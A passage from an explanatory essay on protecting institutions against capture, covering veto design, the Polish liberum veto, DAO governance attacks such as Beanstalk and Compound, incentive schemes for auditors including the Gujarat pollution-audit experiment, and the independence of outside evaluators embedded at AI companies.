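The sizes are for a state or national system. Citizens could also force a topic onto the agenda by petition. The Rules Council would decide how many signatures a petition needs, because the Agenda Council might protect its own power by setting the number too high.

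A company could fill several Interest Panels with its own people, since anyone may volunteer. Bouricius accepts this because these panels can't pass anything. Volunteers for a Review Panel don't choose their subject, so the company can't send its allies to the panel that covers its industry. The Policy Jury hears arguments for and against the bill, then votes by secret ballot without discussion, so one persuasive member can't sway the rest.

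The bodies still share some weaknesses. Several draw their members from volunteers, so the same kinds of people may be overrepresented in each, though the Policy Juries largely avoid this through compulsory service. Professional staff would also serve several of the bodies and might present the arguments to the juries. The Oversight Council is meant to control the staff, and Bouricius suggests letting it hire and fire them, but its members would be newcomers who might need staff to explain the job. For a city, Bouricius suggests a single council to oversee both procedure and staff, which would be cheaper but would mean a company had to capture only one council instead of two.

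East Belgium has a simpler arrangement. In 2019 the parliament of Belgium's German-speaking Community, which has just under 80,000 inhabitants, created a permanent Citizens' Council of 24 members. The council chooses topics and calls separate assemblies of 25 to 50 residents, chosen by lot, to study them. Council members are drawn by lot from earlier assemblies and serve for 18 months. The parliament must respond to an assembly's recommendations but can reject them.

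The council chooses the question and a separate assembly answers it, so the same citizens don't do both, and the assembly doesn't rely on politicians to set its topic. But the council and the assemblies both depend on the parliament for money and administrative support. Early assemblies dealt with nursing care and inclusive education, where a company probably has less to gain than from a merger or a mining licence, so their experience is weak evidence about resistance to capture.

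### What division costs

Requiring several approvals stops good projects as well as bad ones. Laffont illustrates this with a model by the economists Sah and Stiglitz. Suppose each of two reviewers approves 10% of bad projects and rejects 10% of good ones, and their mistakes are independent. If both must approve, 1% of bad projects and 81% of good ones get through. If either can approve, those figures rise to 19% and 99%. With equal error rates like these, requiring both approvals is better only if the expected harm from bad projects exceeds the expected benefit from good ones. That may be true of nuclear plants but not of food stalls. The model also leaves out the time a second review takes.

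Dividing authority also makes it harder to assign blame. If new houses flood, the town that approved them can blame the province's flood maps, and the province can blame the national government for cutting the province's mapping budget. Voters may be unable to tell which body gave in to the developer, or whether any did.

Each body also needs people who understand the subject. Where experts are scarce, dividing them among several bodies may leave each one dependent on the industry's knowledge. Laffont therefore advised developing countries to begin with fairly centralised regulators for technical services such as electricity and telecommunications, and divide them later as more people gain expertise. Local authorities could manage water from the start, because that work needs more local knowledge and less technical skill.

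Local bodies may be easier to capture than national ones. Madison expected a small society to contain fewer interests, making it easier for one to dominate. A factory that employs half a town has far more influence there than it could have over a whole country. But local voters may hold officials to account more easily, because each vote has a better chance of affecting the result. Research cited by Laffont suggests that in the United States, moving regulation from local franchising to state agencies led to more capture by industry. The economists Bardhan and Mookherjee, whom Laffont also cites, concluded that theory alone can't show which level is easier to capture.

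Whether dividing authority makes capture harder also depends on how many local bodies must approve a company's plans. A quarry company with one site has to win over only one town, while a retailer that wants 200 shops may need permission from 200 towns. If a licence from one place is valid everywhere, a company can apply wherever the regulator is weakest. Dividing authority among territories then makes capture easier, because a company that captures one regulator can operate in the whole country.

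## When does a veto protect the public, and when is the veto itself captured?

A veto is the power to block or suspend a decision without the power to make one. Each extra veto, like a unanimity rule or a second chamber, makes it harder for a narrow interest to push a change through but easier for it to block one.

Suppose a company has an independent 10% chance of capturing each veto holder:

| Veto holders | Chance of capturing all, to force a change | Chance of capturing at least one, to block a change |
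|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |
| 10 | Almost zero | 65% |

In practice the gap is wider, because the company can choose whom to bribe. If three veto holders would want bribes of 5, 20 and 50, the company must pay all three, 75 in total, to force a change through, but only 5 to block one.

### What vetoes do to policy

*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is required to change existing policy. The United States has three: the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president. The theory predicts that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows or their preferences move further apart.

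Suppose a pollution limit can be set anywhere from 0 to 100 and now stands at 80. One chamber wants 20 and another wants 60, and each accepts any limit closer to its ideal than 80 is. The chamber that wants 60 rejects anything below 40, so only limits between 40 and 80 can pass. If a president who wants 90 also has a veto, no change can pass. But a president who wants 40 would accept everything both chambers accept, so that president's veto makes no difference. Tsebelis says the other players "absorb" such a veto.

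The absorption rule explains why a formal veto may matter in one year and not in another. A French president who belongs to the parliamentary majority rarely has reason to block its decrees. François Mitterrand, who faced a hostile majority, refused to sign some of its decrees, but the majority then passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto.

The rule doesn't account for capture because it takes each player's preferences as given. A bribe changes what a veto holder will accept, so the cheapest way to block a reform may be to bribe a president whose veto looked redundant.

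For Tsebelis, whether stability is good or bad depends on whether one likes the existing policy. Until 1987, governments in what became the European Union normally decided by unanimity. A firm that profited from national trade barriers needed only one sympathetic government to keep them. After a treaty introduced qualified majority voting, governments took up hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years.

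The outcome also depends on who writes the proposal. In the pollution example without a president, the chamber that wants 20 would propose 40, the lowest limit the other would tolerate. If the other chamber wrote the proposal, it would choose 60. *Veto Power and Legislation* (McCarty and Poole, 1995) applies this reasoning to the US president. Congress need only leave the president no worse off than before, so the veto alone gives little influence over what a law contains. The paper's data on votes from 1961 to 1986 supported the basic model but contradicted several of its predictions, perhaps because presidents also influence which proposals Congress considers.

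A captured veto holder can therefore keep a weak rule in place more easily than it can write a new one, unless it can trade its veto for something else.

### The liberum veto

The Sejm, the parliament of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, had perhaps the most extreme veto of any legislature. From the mid-17th century, a single deputy could use the liberum veto to end a session and annul everything it had agreed. The deputies were nobles, and the veto rested on the idea that all nobles were equal, so a majority could not bind even one of them.

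The veto began as a defence against concentrated power. The nobility elected the king, and in the 1650s and 1660s the king's supporters wanted to choose his successor while he was still alive. Opponents feared losing their liberties and used the veto to block the change. After a civil war, they had the veto written into the country's fundamental laws in 1669.

Foreign governments soon found that they could use the veto too. In *Between Liberty and Crisis*, Perłakowski (2021) describes an informal alliance of Russia, Prussia and France to wreck sessions between 1729 and 1732. French diplomats worked on the principle that every Sejm under the Saxon Wettin kings should fail. In 1744 Russia brought about the collapse of a Sejm that was to enlarge the army and reform the treasury, which would have made the country harder to dominate. During the reign of Augustus III, from 1734 to 1763, only the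 Sejm of 1736 passed any laws.

The historian Jacek Jędruch counted 28 sessions that ended this way between 1697 and 1763, and attributed 11 to Russia and seven each to Prussia and France. Each of the three governments could pursue its own aims by keeping Poland from acting, so they did not need to agree on what Poland should do.

Polish nobles also used the veto for private ends. According to Perłakowski, Kazimierz Pac broke up the session of 1701–02 because the king had passed him over for a court office. In 1754 the Czartoryski family ended a session because they feared it would annul their recent division of a great estate with other magnates.

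The veto was one of several causes of the Sejm's paralysis. In 1740 a faction exploited a quarrel over taxes until the session ended without a decision, and in 1746 time ran out after deputies objected to debating by candlelight. Abolishing the veto would not have stopped Russian interference. In 1732 the Russian envoy had orders to organise a revolt of nobles against the king if attempts to disrupt the Sejm failed.

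While the Sejm did nothing, power moved to regional assemblies that the great landowners dominated. Tsebelis expects a similar shift in modern states, where judges and officials may start making policy if the legislature can't. So someone who captures a veto can also indirectly decide who governs in the legislature's place.

The nobles could get around the veto by declaring a session a "confederation", which voted by majority. A confederated Sejm abolished the liberum veto in 1791, but Russia and Prussia took more of the country's territory two years later.

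### Comparing designs

Several features made the liberum veto easy to capture. A single deputy could use it, for any reason or none, and nobody could override it. It also destroyed the whole session's work, not just one law. Other veto designs change one or more of these features.

| Design | Capture it resists | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute veto with one holder | A change that serves a narrow interest | Capturing the holder is enough to block every reform |
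| Override by a large majority | Blocking of a widely supported reform | A captor with that majority can ignore the veto |
| Suspensive veto, which only delays | Permanent blocking | A delay past a deadline may be all the captor needs |
| Listed grounds only | Trading the veto for unrelated favours | Someone must judge whether the grounds apply |
| Expiry unless renewed | A veto holder who becomes entrenched | A captor can wait for the veto to lapse |
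| Collective veto | Blocking through one cheap member | Absences and stalling can disable it |
| Written reasons | Secret deals | A captured holder can invent plausible reasons |

Two-thirds of each chamber of Congress can override the US president's veto. Some of the constitution's framers wanted an absolute veto, while others wanted the president to need the consent of a panel of judges. McCarty and Poole count 1,448 regular vetoes from 1789 to 1992, of which Congress overrode 104, or 7%. This rate may understate the override's effect, because presidents may avoid vetoes they expect to lose, just as Congress may drop bills it expects the president to block. Congress had no chance to override another 1,067 "pocket vetoes", in which the president leaves a bill unsigned after Congress has adjourned.

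A collective veto changes the odds of capture the most. Suppose a committee of eight needs five votes to block a project. A captor must control at least five members to block a good project, but only four to get a harmful one through, because the other four can't reach the threshold. If each member independently has a 10% chance of being captured, the captor has about a 0.04% chance of controlling at least five and a 0.5% chance of controlling at least four. If any member could veto alone, the captor would have a 57% chance of controlling a veto.

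Absences shift this balance. Tsebelis points out that a rule requiring half of all members requires two-thirds of those present when a quarter are away, and everyone present when half are away. In the committee of eight, two absences mean that five of the remaining six must agree to a veto, and four absences make a veto impossible. A captor who wants the project approved could therefore gain as much from scheduling a meeting when members can't attend as from bribing someone.

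An absolute veto makes most sense when a decision could do quick, irreversible harm, such as emptying a treasury, and the existing situation is tolerable. When the existing rules serve a narrow interest, a veto that only delays a decision or that can be overridden is safer.

### When software carries out the vote

DAOs are an unusual test of these designs because software can carry out a vote without waiting for an official. On 17 April 2022 an attacker took over a vote at Beanstalk, a DAO that issued a digital currency meant to keep a steady value. The attacker used a flash loan, which is taken out and repaid within a single blockchain transaction. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) puts the theft at about $77 million in users' assets, not counting Beanstalk's own tokens. *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit*, by the security firm CertiK, puts the attacker's profit at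 $76 million and estimates the total loss at $182 million.

The attack worked as follows:

1. The attacker bought some voting power and submitted a proposal that would hand over the funds.
2. The attacker waited 24 hours, after which Beanstalk's emergency procedure allowed quick execution.
3. The attacker borrowed at least $350 million and converted it into enough voting power to pass the proposal.
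4. The software executed the proposal and released the funds.

Beanstalk's waiting period let members see the proposal, but it ended before the proposal's backer borrowed the money to pass it. A delay between the vote and its execution would have given members a chance to react. Many DAOs also count only tokens that voters held before voting began, which prevents anyone from using a flash loan to gain votes.

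That rule doesn't stop someone from buying votes in advance and keeping them. Compound, a DAO that runs a lending service, lets holders of its COMP token vote on how to spend its treasury. In 2024 a group called the Golden Boys, led by an investor known as Humpy, asked for some of the treasury's tokens to invest in its own product. Compound's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024) records 118,530 votes for and 578,660 against a version proposed on 15 July.

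Nine days later the group tried again with Proposal 289, which requested 499,000 COMP. The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024) reports that it passed on 28 July by 682,191 votes to 633,636. Since the earlier vote, opposition had grown by about 55,000 votes and support by about 564,000. The proposal's text on Compound's voting site described the sum as 5% of the treasury's idle COMP, but an earlier Compound proposal had used the same percentage for 92,000 COMP. Unless those holdings had grown more than fivefold, at least one of the figures was wrong.

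Michael Lewellen, a security adviser to Compound, linked the result to accounts that had been buying COMP on the open market, and said persisting against the wishes of the other delegates could count as a governance attack. Humpy replied that talk of stealing was misleading, because the contract limited what the group could do with the tokens. A delegate from the trading firm Wintermute objected that Compound's members could vote to allow a withdrawal but would then have to trust the group to carry it out.

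The Golden Boys had followed the voting rules, and a single bad investment would not be capture. But critics had reason to worry that the group's influence would last. Unchained's *Compound Governance Attackers Agree to Cancel Proposal in Exchange for Staking Product* cites estimates that the tokens could have given Humpy enough votes to influence later decisions. The Block also describes a struggle at Balancer, another DAO, where Humpy had controlled more than half the votes cast in 2022.

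The two sides settled before the software moved any money. According to *Strengthening DeFi*, by Compound's security contractor OpenZeppelin, the Golden Boys cancelled the proposal in return for a scheme to share fees with COMP holders. Compound queues approved proposals before executing them, which left time for a deal. Even so, winning the vote had given the group something to bargain with.

### Delays and emergency vetoes

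A delay helps only if someone can use it to stop the decision. ENS, a DAO that manages names for blockchain addresses, waited two days before executing each approved proposal, but cancelling one required another vote, which an attacker with enough tokens could also win. Its members estimated that, in some market conditions, an attacker could have gained up to three times the cost of the attack. ENS first assigned 3.8 million tokens to a contract that could only vote against proposals. Its members then proposed giving a security council a separate veto.

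Compound created a similar role, the Proposal Guardian, after the dispute with the Golden Boys. A small group chosen from the community, the Compound multisig, shares control of an account that can cancel malicious proposals. This power expires unless Compound's members renew it. It lapsed on 17 February 2025, before the members had received a renewal proposal. According to the next Compound proposal, the same thing happened on 11 September 2025. An attacker who tracked the expiry dates could have acted in either gap.

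In February 2026 the Compound Foundation (2026) proposed moving the next expiry from September 2026 to February 2030. A longer term means fewer gaps, but members have to decide less often whether they still trust the group.

Other DAOs give the veto to people whose votes do not depend on the same tokens. At Optimism, which runs a network built on Ethereum, token holders approve software upgrades and a separate Citizens' House can veto them. Each member of the House has one vote, and buying tokens does not add more. Optimism also created an Anti-Capture Commission of experienced delegates to warn the Citizens' House if a few large holders took over the token vote. The veto is separate from the token vote only if whoever selects the citizens is independent of the large token holders.

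Lido, a service that pools customers' Ethereum deposits, adopted a system called dual governance in 2025. Customers who object to a decision by Lido's governing body, the DAO, can lock up their deposit tokens in protest. If they lock up 1% of the total, the software delays the decision, and the delay grows as more people join. At 10%, it halts the DAO's decisions until the protesters have withdrawn their money. Customers therefore don't have to trust a council to protect them, but 1% of such a large pool is a lot of money, and one wealthy objector can reach that threshold more easily than thousands of small ones.

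Spencer Graham, writing as spengrah, claims that dispersed, automatic execution is the chief protection against capture. Graham called the risk at the decision stage "not catastrophic" because a decision by itself does not move any resources. At Beanstalk, however, whoever won the vote could trigger execution at once. Automatic execution had removed the danger that a treasurer would ignore the vote, but it also let whoever captured the vote take the treasury.

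Graham could reply that power at Beanstalk was no longer dispersed once one borrower held most of the votes. That is fair, but then the distribution of votes needs protection too. Compound and ENS both responded to threats by giving a few people the power to stop execution. Beanstalk's developers also had to shut off voting and pause the system by hand, but by then the money was gone. Dispersed execution defends well against insiders, but in these cases it needed a delay and an independent veto to protect against someone who could buy or borrow the vote.

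### A veto over the transfer of AI research

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, propose vetoes to keep AI research out of certain military and surveillance systems. They argue that universities and companies produce ethics statements without giving anyone the authority to stop a harmful use. Their veto would apply when a university licenses its research or a licensee uses it, and only on listed grounds, such as autonomous weapons without meaningful human control or mass surveillance of ethnic minorities.

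In one example, a university committee has three researchers, two experts in ethics or policy, two representatives of affected communities and one lawyer. A project may go ahead unless at least five of the eight members vote to veto it within 30 days. The committee publishes its reasons and reconsiders each veto every year, and researchers can appeal. Universities could write the resulting restrictions into licences, and funders could refuse grants to universities that ignored them.

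Sahoo and colleagues support the idea with a simple model. If responsibility passes through n organisations, and each coordinates with probability α, the enforceable share of responsibility is α^(n−1)/n. With six organisations and α at 0.95, this is about 13%. Adding a veto raises it to 100%, but only because the model assumes that a veto always works. Their precedents are more informative. In the United States, review boards can stop research on human subjects before it starts, and they credit these boards with preventing the worst abuses. They also concede that universities' interests may capture the boards.

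The same could happen here. The university's faculty would elect or appoint six of the eight members, and the university may earn money from the licence or depend on the company for grants. A company that wants a transfer approved need only keep four members from voting for a veto, or delay the committee for 30 days. Allowing transfers by default protects researchers from endless obstruction, but it also rewards stalling.

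The proposal's limits are not entirely clear. Sahoo and colleagues say that researchers should remain free to publish, yet one of their examples requires the committee to review certain work before publication. In another, a paper's explicit discussion of weapons applications can help trigger a veto, which would give researchers who want to avoid review a reason to leave the risks out of their papers.

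Sahoo and colleagues consider the danger that governments could use the veto to suppress inconvenient research. They argue that listed grounds, mixed committees, appeals and public reasons would make this harder. They also argue that without a veto, military use is left almost unchecked. They say much less about established companies, which could benefit from a veto even if nobody had captured it.

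Suppose a large company already sells a surveillance system, and a start-up wants to license a competing technology from a university. If a committee vetoes the new licence, the existing product stays in place. The large company could encourage a veto by supporting sincere objectors and giving them evidence to present to the committee. The start-up's product might be just as dangerous as the existing one, so the veto could be justified by that danger and still entrench the large company.

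Sahoo and colleagues argue that universal rules would put everyone under the same constraints. But their main methods work through universities, public research funders, conferences and repositories that share software. An established company that develops its models in-house and sells them directly depends on these much less than a start-up does. Applying the same grounds for a veto to systems already in use would reduce the established company's advantage, but a university committee has no authority over a product that contains none of the university's research.

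## Who should choose, pay and check the auditors?

A committee can veto a harmful project only if it knows what the project involves, and its information often comes from the company that wants approval. An auditor can check that information independently. But auditors can skip the work or take bribes, so somebody has to check them too, and each new checker seems to need another. The Roman poet Juvenal raised this problem when he asked who would guard the guards.

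### Guards in a circle

In his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) argued that guarding the guards doesn't require an endless line of them. One way to avoid this is to have the guards watch each other in a circle. Guard 1 watches a treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. Three guards are then enough, provided that a guard who is being watched stays honest.

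Hurwicz also described lines of oversight that end without forming a circle. Some people refuse to take part in corruption and have enough power or respect to restrain others, and well-run societies try to make them judges and rulers. Voters can dismiss a supervisor who tolerates corrupt inspectors. Ambition can also lead officials to act against corruption. In one agency, staff took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs, until senior judicial officials organised a sting that led to arrests and advanced their own careers.

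The circle fails if all three guards agree to split the treasure. Strulovici (2021) adds in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* that each guard has some indirect control over the guard who watches them, which makes such a deal easier.

When monitors form a straight line, each checking the one before, the rewards for honesty may have to keep growing. Suppose a thief faces a fine of 100. An investigator needs a reward of at least 100 for exposing the thief, because otherwise the thief can offer more for silence. But that reward tempts the investigator to accuse people without investigating. If the next monitor catches two-thirds of false accusations, the fine for making one has to be at least 150. That monitor then needs a reward of at least 150 to turn down hush money, which pushes the next fine up to 225. By the tenth monitor, the reward has passed 3,800. Strulovici proves that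 if investigations sometimes fail and neighbours in the line can make deals, no set of rewards with an upper limit will keep purely selfish monitors honest.

Real monitors are not all purely selfish, and they can't always make deals safely. The proof is still a good reason to keep the chain of monitors short and to end it with people who want the truth for reasons other than the reward.

### Testing a monitor in secret

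*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) shows how to pay a monitor whose work nobody else can see. For example, Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a shortage, or for reporting a full till, he can make that report without looking. A flat wage gives him no reason to lie, but it also gives him no reason to count the money.

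Ann can solve this by sometimes taking money from the till without telling Bob, and paying him only if his report matches what she did. Suppose Bob considers the effort of counting equivalent to losing $9, and Ann takes money on one night in ten, chosen at random. She pays him $90 for correctly reporting a shortage, $10 for correctly reporting a full till, and nothing for a wrong report.

| What Bob does | Average pay per night | Average after effort |
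|---|---|---|
| Always reports a full till | $9 | $9 |
| Always reports a shortage | $9 | $9 |
| Counts and reports truthfully | $18 | $9 |

If the payments are slightly higher, counting is Bob's best choice. The rewards must be bigger when the tests are rarer. If Ann takes money on one night in a hundred, Bob has to earn at least $900 for catching it.

Many organisations already run tests like this. US airport security staff sometimes find images of bombs superimposed on their screens. Police investigators in New York and Oakland dropped wallets of marked money near randomly chosen officers to see whether they would hand in the full amount.

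The tester has to know the right answer. If a waiter had stolen the money and Bob reported it, Bob would lose his pay, because Ann would be expecting a full till. The monitor also mustn't hear about the tests. In another version of the model, an employer secretly tells a worker to slack off now and then, and pays the monitor for noticing. Rahman concedes that the worker could pass these instructions on to the monitor, and both could then avoid any effort.

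The method fails completely if the worker runs the tests and pays the monitor. The worker can write down one instruction and do the opposite, so an accurate report counts as wrong and the monitor is paid nothing. A company that hires its own auditor has similar power because it decides what counts as good work.

### An experiment with polluting factories

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the existing system, each plant chose and paid its auditor, who visited in three seasons and sent pollution readings to the state regulator.

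The rules already limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant, required its teams to get a new certificate every two years, and let the regulator disqualify anyone who filed inaccurate reports. Even so, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

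The researchers and the regulator randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
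4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning their auditors. At these plants, 29% of audits falsely reported readings below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Auditors under the new system were 23 percentage points less likely to report compliance falsely, a fall of 80%.

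Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the incentives caused the improvement and that the new system hadn't simply attracted more honest firms.

The plants also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, including cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit.

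### What the experiment leaves open

The plants received all the changes as one package, so the experiment can't show which part did the work. Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped in the second year. They also argue that the parts depend on one another:

- Higher pay without re-measurement would leave auditors free to take side payments.
- Re-measurement without random assignment would leave them wanting a reputation for leniency, because plants would still decide whom to hire next.
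- Random assignment without adequate pay would give them clients but not enough money to do the work.

This is plausible, but it means that a government that copies only the cheapest part shouldn't expect the same result.

The package also made no significant difference to the share of plants that submitted no audit report, which was between 26% and 36% in a given year. Some of these plants had closed or changed their products, but others chose to risk a penalty. A good auditing system can't help with cases that never enter it, which was also the problem in Madagascar when customs staff kept import declarations out of a random draw.

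It is unclear whether the gains would last. The package ran for two years on money raised for the study, and the researchers took their final pollution measurements about six months after the last audit visits, so plants and auditors had little time to find ways around the new rules. But a permanent system might give auditors a stronger reason to be honest, because dishonest auditors would risk losing many years of well-paid work instead of two.

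### Who audits AI companies?

The Gujarat package changed who chose the auditor, who paid, who rechecked the results and what the pay depended on. The same four questions apply to AI developers, which began admitting more outside evaluators in late 2026.

AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, in September 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before there are agreed standards to audit against. If each company picks and pays its own auditor, the Accord will repeat the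 arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, avoids part of this problem. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to an employee's. Here is how it compares with the two systems in Gujarat:

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | A random draw | Anthropic, with METR's agreement |
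| Who pays? | The plant | A central pool | METR's donors |
| Who can recheck the results? | The regulator, which rarely did | Independent engineering colleges | Outsiders, using only the evidence that Anthropic lets METR publish |
| What does the auditor stand to lose? | Future clients, after a harsh report | Pay, after an inaccurate report | Access, if Anthropic withdraws it |

METR does best on payment. It reports that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use large amounts of free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell use of their models. This is a smaller conflict of interest than a fee, but METR would have to replace the tokens if a company stopped supplying them.

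Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a commercial interest in customers trusting the technology. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. A central pool like Gujarat's would be one way to fund the work, perhaps with a fee on every developer and an outside body to distribute the money.

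OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Having four assessors makes it less likely that one lenient or mistaken group will decide what the public hears, though OpenAI chose all four. METR works at both companies, so it can compare them, but a weakness at METR could also affect the oversight of both.

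### Publishing a conclusion without the evidence

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove some of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from that report, and that METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended on the redacted information.

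Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's attempt to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the project, holding about 15 interviews and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if it were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

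Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Earlier in the year, by contrast, METR ran a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, apart from the cases it had marked, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

Anthropic's reasons for secrecy are reasonable but limited. In its October announcement, Anthropic argued that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some of it, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It said the redactions in METR's report were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. A detailed account of what makes AI research faster could well do that.

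But a company could give the same reasons for hiding something embarrassing, and METR can tell when that happens but a reader can't. METR's right to describe the gaps makes redaction much less harmful than a veto. The reader still has to trust METR's reading of the evidence. METR notes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have drawn a different conclusion.

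Some evidence suggests that the arrangement can produce unwelcome findings. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that in the private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR saw both versions and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. Under the old system in Gujarat, an auditor who wrote this about a client might have lost the next contract.

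### Can METR hold Anthropic to account?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Gyges was responding to an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Bank supervisors can have a government's authority behind them, but Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, quoting its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties that close would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

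An earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, explained that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. METR has much better access now. The independence that Anthropic asks of evaluators covers company shares and financial or operational dependence, but friendships are harder to regulate. Research cited by Duflo and colleagues suggests that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results show that better incentives can still improve reporting, but those auditors visited a plant for only about three days a year. Evaluators who work in a company's offices every day have far more opportunity to adopt its point of view.

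Gyges is right about authority. METR can publish its findings, and bad publicity may hurt a company that presents itself as careful. But the plants in Gujarat probably cleaned up because a regulator that could shut them down was about to receive accurate readings. If nobody has the power to act on an evaluator's findings, even honest reports may change little.

Rechecking would be easier to add. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. (Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.) Even when the evidence is confidential, a second evaluator could examine a random sample of it and publish whether it reached the same conclusions, much as random rechecks can test the work of an AI component.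 An outside body could also use Rahman's method and hide a known violation in a company's records to see whether the evaluators report it. The company would have to cooperate, but it shouldn't design or grade the test.

### Government evaluators

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the draft would also create a regulator and let the government block dangerous models. The companies would no longer choose their evaluators, who would work for a government that could act on their findings. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

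Public employment doesn't guarantee independence. Japan's nuclear regulator was a state body, and the industry still captured it. An AI evaluator on a government salary might hope for a much better-paid job at the company under review, which is a reason to restrict such moves for some years afterwards.

Random assignment could also be hard to copy, though it was the part of the Gujarat package that most directly stopped plants from seeking out a lenient auditor. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and their task was to take standard measurements. Few people can judge whether an unreleased AI model is dangerous, so there would be few auditors to draw from. The government could start by assigning the more routine work at random, such as checking whether a company ran the tests it promised to run, while it trains more people for the rest.

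## How can the rules for changing the rules be protected?

Every other safeguard depends on the amendment rule, which determines who may change the rules and how. A legislature that creates a strict regulator, for example, can also abolish it. Someone who bribes a committee has to pay again for the next decision, but whoever controls the amendment rule can lawfully change who sits on the committee, how long they serve and whether a court may object.

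If a simple majority of a city council can repeal all of the city's safeguards, and a developer has a 10% chance of winning over that majority, the city's risk of capture is at least 10%, however many safeguards it adds.

### Ways to make a rule harder to change

| Tool | Example | How a captor can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Supermajority | The US constitution normally requires two-thirds of each chamber of Congress and three-quarters of the states to agree | Win a much larger share of seats than of votes |
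| Two successive legislatures | Sweden has long required two identical votes with a general election between them | Rewrite the electoral law before the election |
| Referendum | Ireland puts every constitutional amendment to its voters | Control the question, the timing or the news |
| Unamendable clause | Germany forbids amendments that affect certain principles, including human dignity and democracy | Replace the judges who enforce the clause |
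| Court review of amendments | India's Supreme Court strikes down amendments that damage the constitution's "basic structure" | Capture the court |

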